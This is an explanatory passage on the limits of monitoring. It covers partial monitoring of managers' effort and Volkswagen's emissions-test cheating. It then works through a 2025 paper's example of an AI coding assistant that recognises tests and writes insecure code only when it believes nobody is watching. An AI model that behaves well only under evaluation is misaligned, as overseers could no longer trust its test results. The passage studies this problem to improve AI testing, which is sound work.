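None of these schemes can punish a deviation that looks the same as compliance, and adding independent evaluators doesn't help if none of them can tell the two apart.

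The evaluator may see large deviations and miss small ones. *Partial Monitoring, Managerial Compensation, and the Internal Efficiency of the Firm* (Lülfesmann, 1998) studies a principal who can prove that a manager's effort fell below a certain level, but can prove nothing about effort above it. If plaster must dry for 10 hours, but the client can prove a violation only when it dried for less than 6, a heavy fine makes the builder wait 6 hours but gives him no reason to wait longer.

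Lülfesmann finds that such monitoring can even reduce the effort the principal asks for. Suppose half the managers are abler and produce 0.3 more than the others with the same effort, and effort e costs any manager e²/2. Without monitoring, the principal asks the less able managers for an effort of 0.7 and has to pay the abler ones extra so that they don't pose as less able. If the principal can prove that a manager's effort was below 0.5, it asks the less able for only 0.5. An abler manager then gains nothing by posing as less able, so the principal no longer has to pay the abler ones extra.

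An agent can also hide its deviations by behaving well only when it is being watched. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced pollution. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that runs 1,000 tests on an AI coding assistant with a 50% chance of being misaligned, which here means preferring to write insecure code. If a misaligned assistant had a 1% chance of writing insecure code in each task, passing every test would reduce the odds that the assistant is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. If a misaligned assistant could always recognise a test, it would pass them all, so a perfect score would leave the probability of misalignment at 50%.

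Tests can become uninformative even if the assistant recognises only some of them. If it recognises 99% of them and writes insecure code in 1% of the rest, passing every test lowers the chance that it is misaligned only from 50% to 47.5%. If it recognises just half, the chance falls to 0.7%. But an assistant that misbehaves only when it is certain that nobody is testing it would pass every test, even if it recognised none of them.
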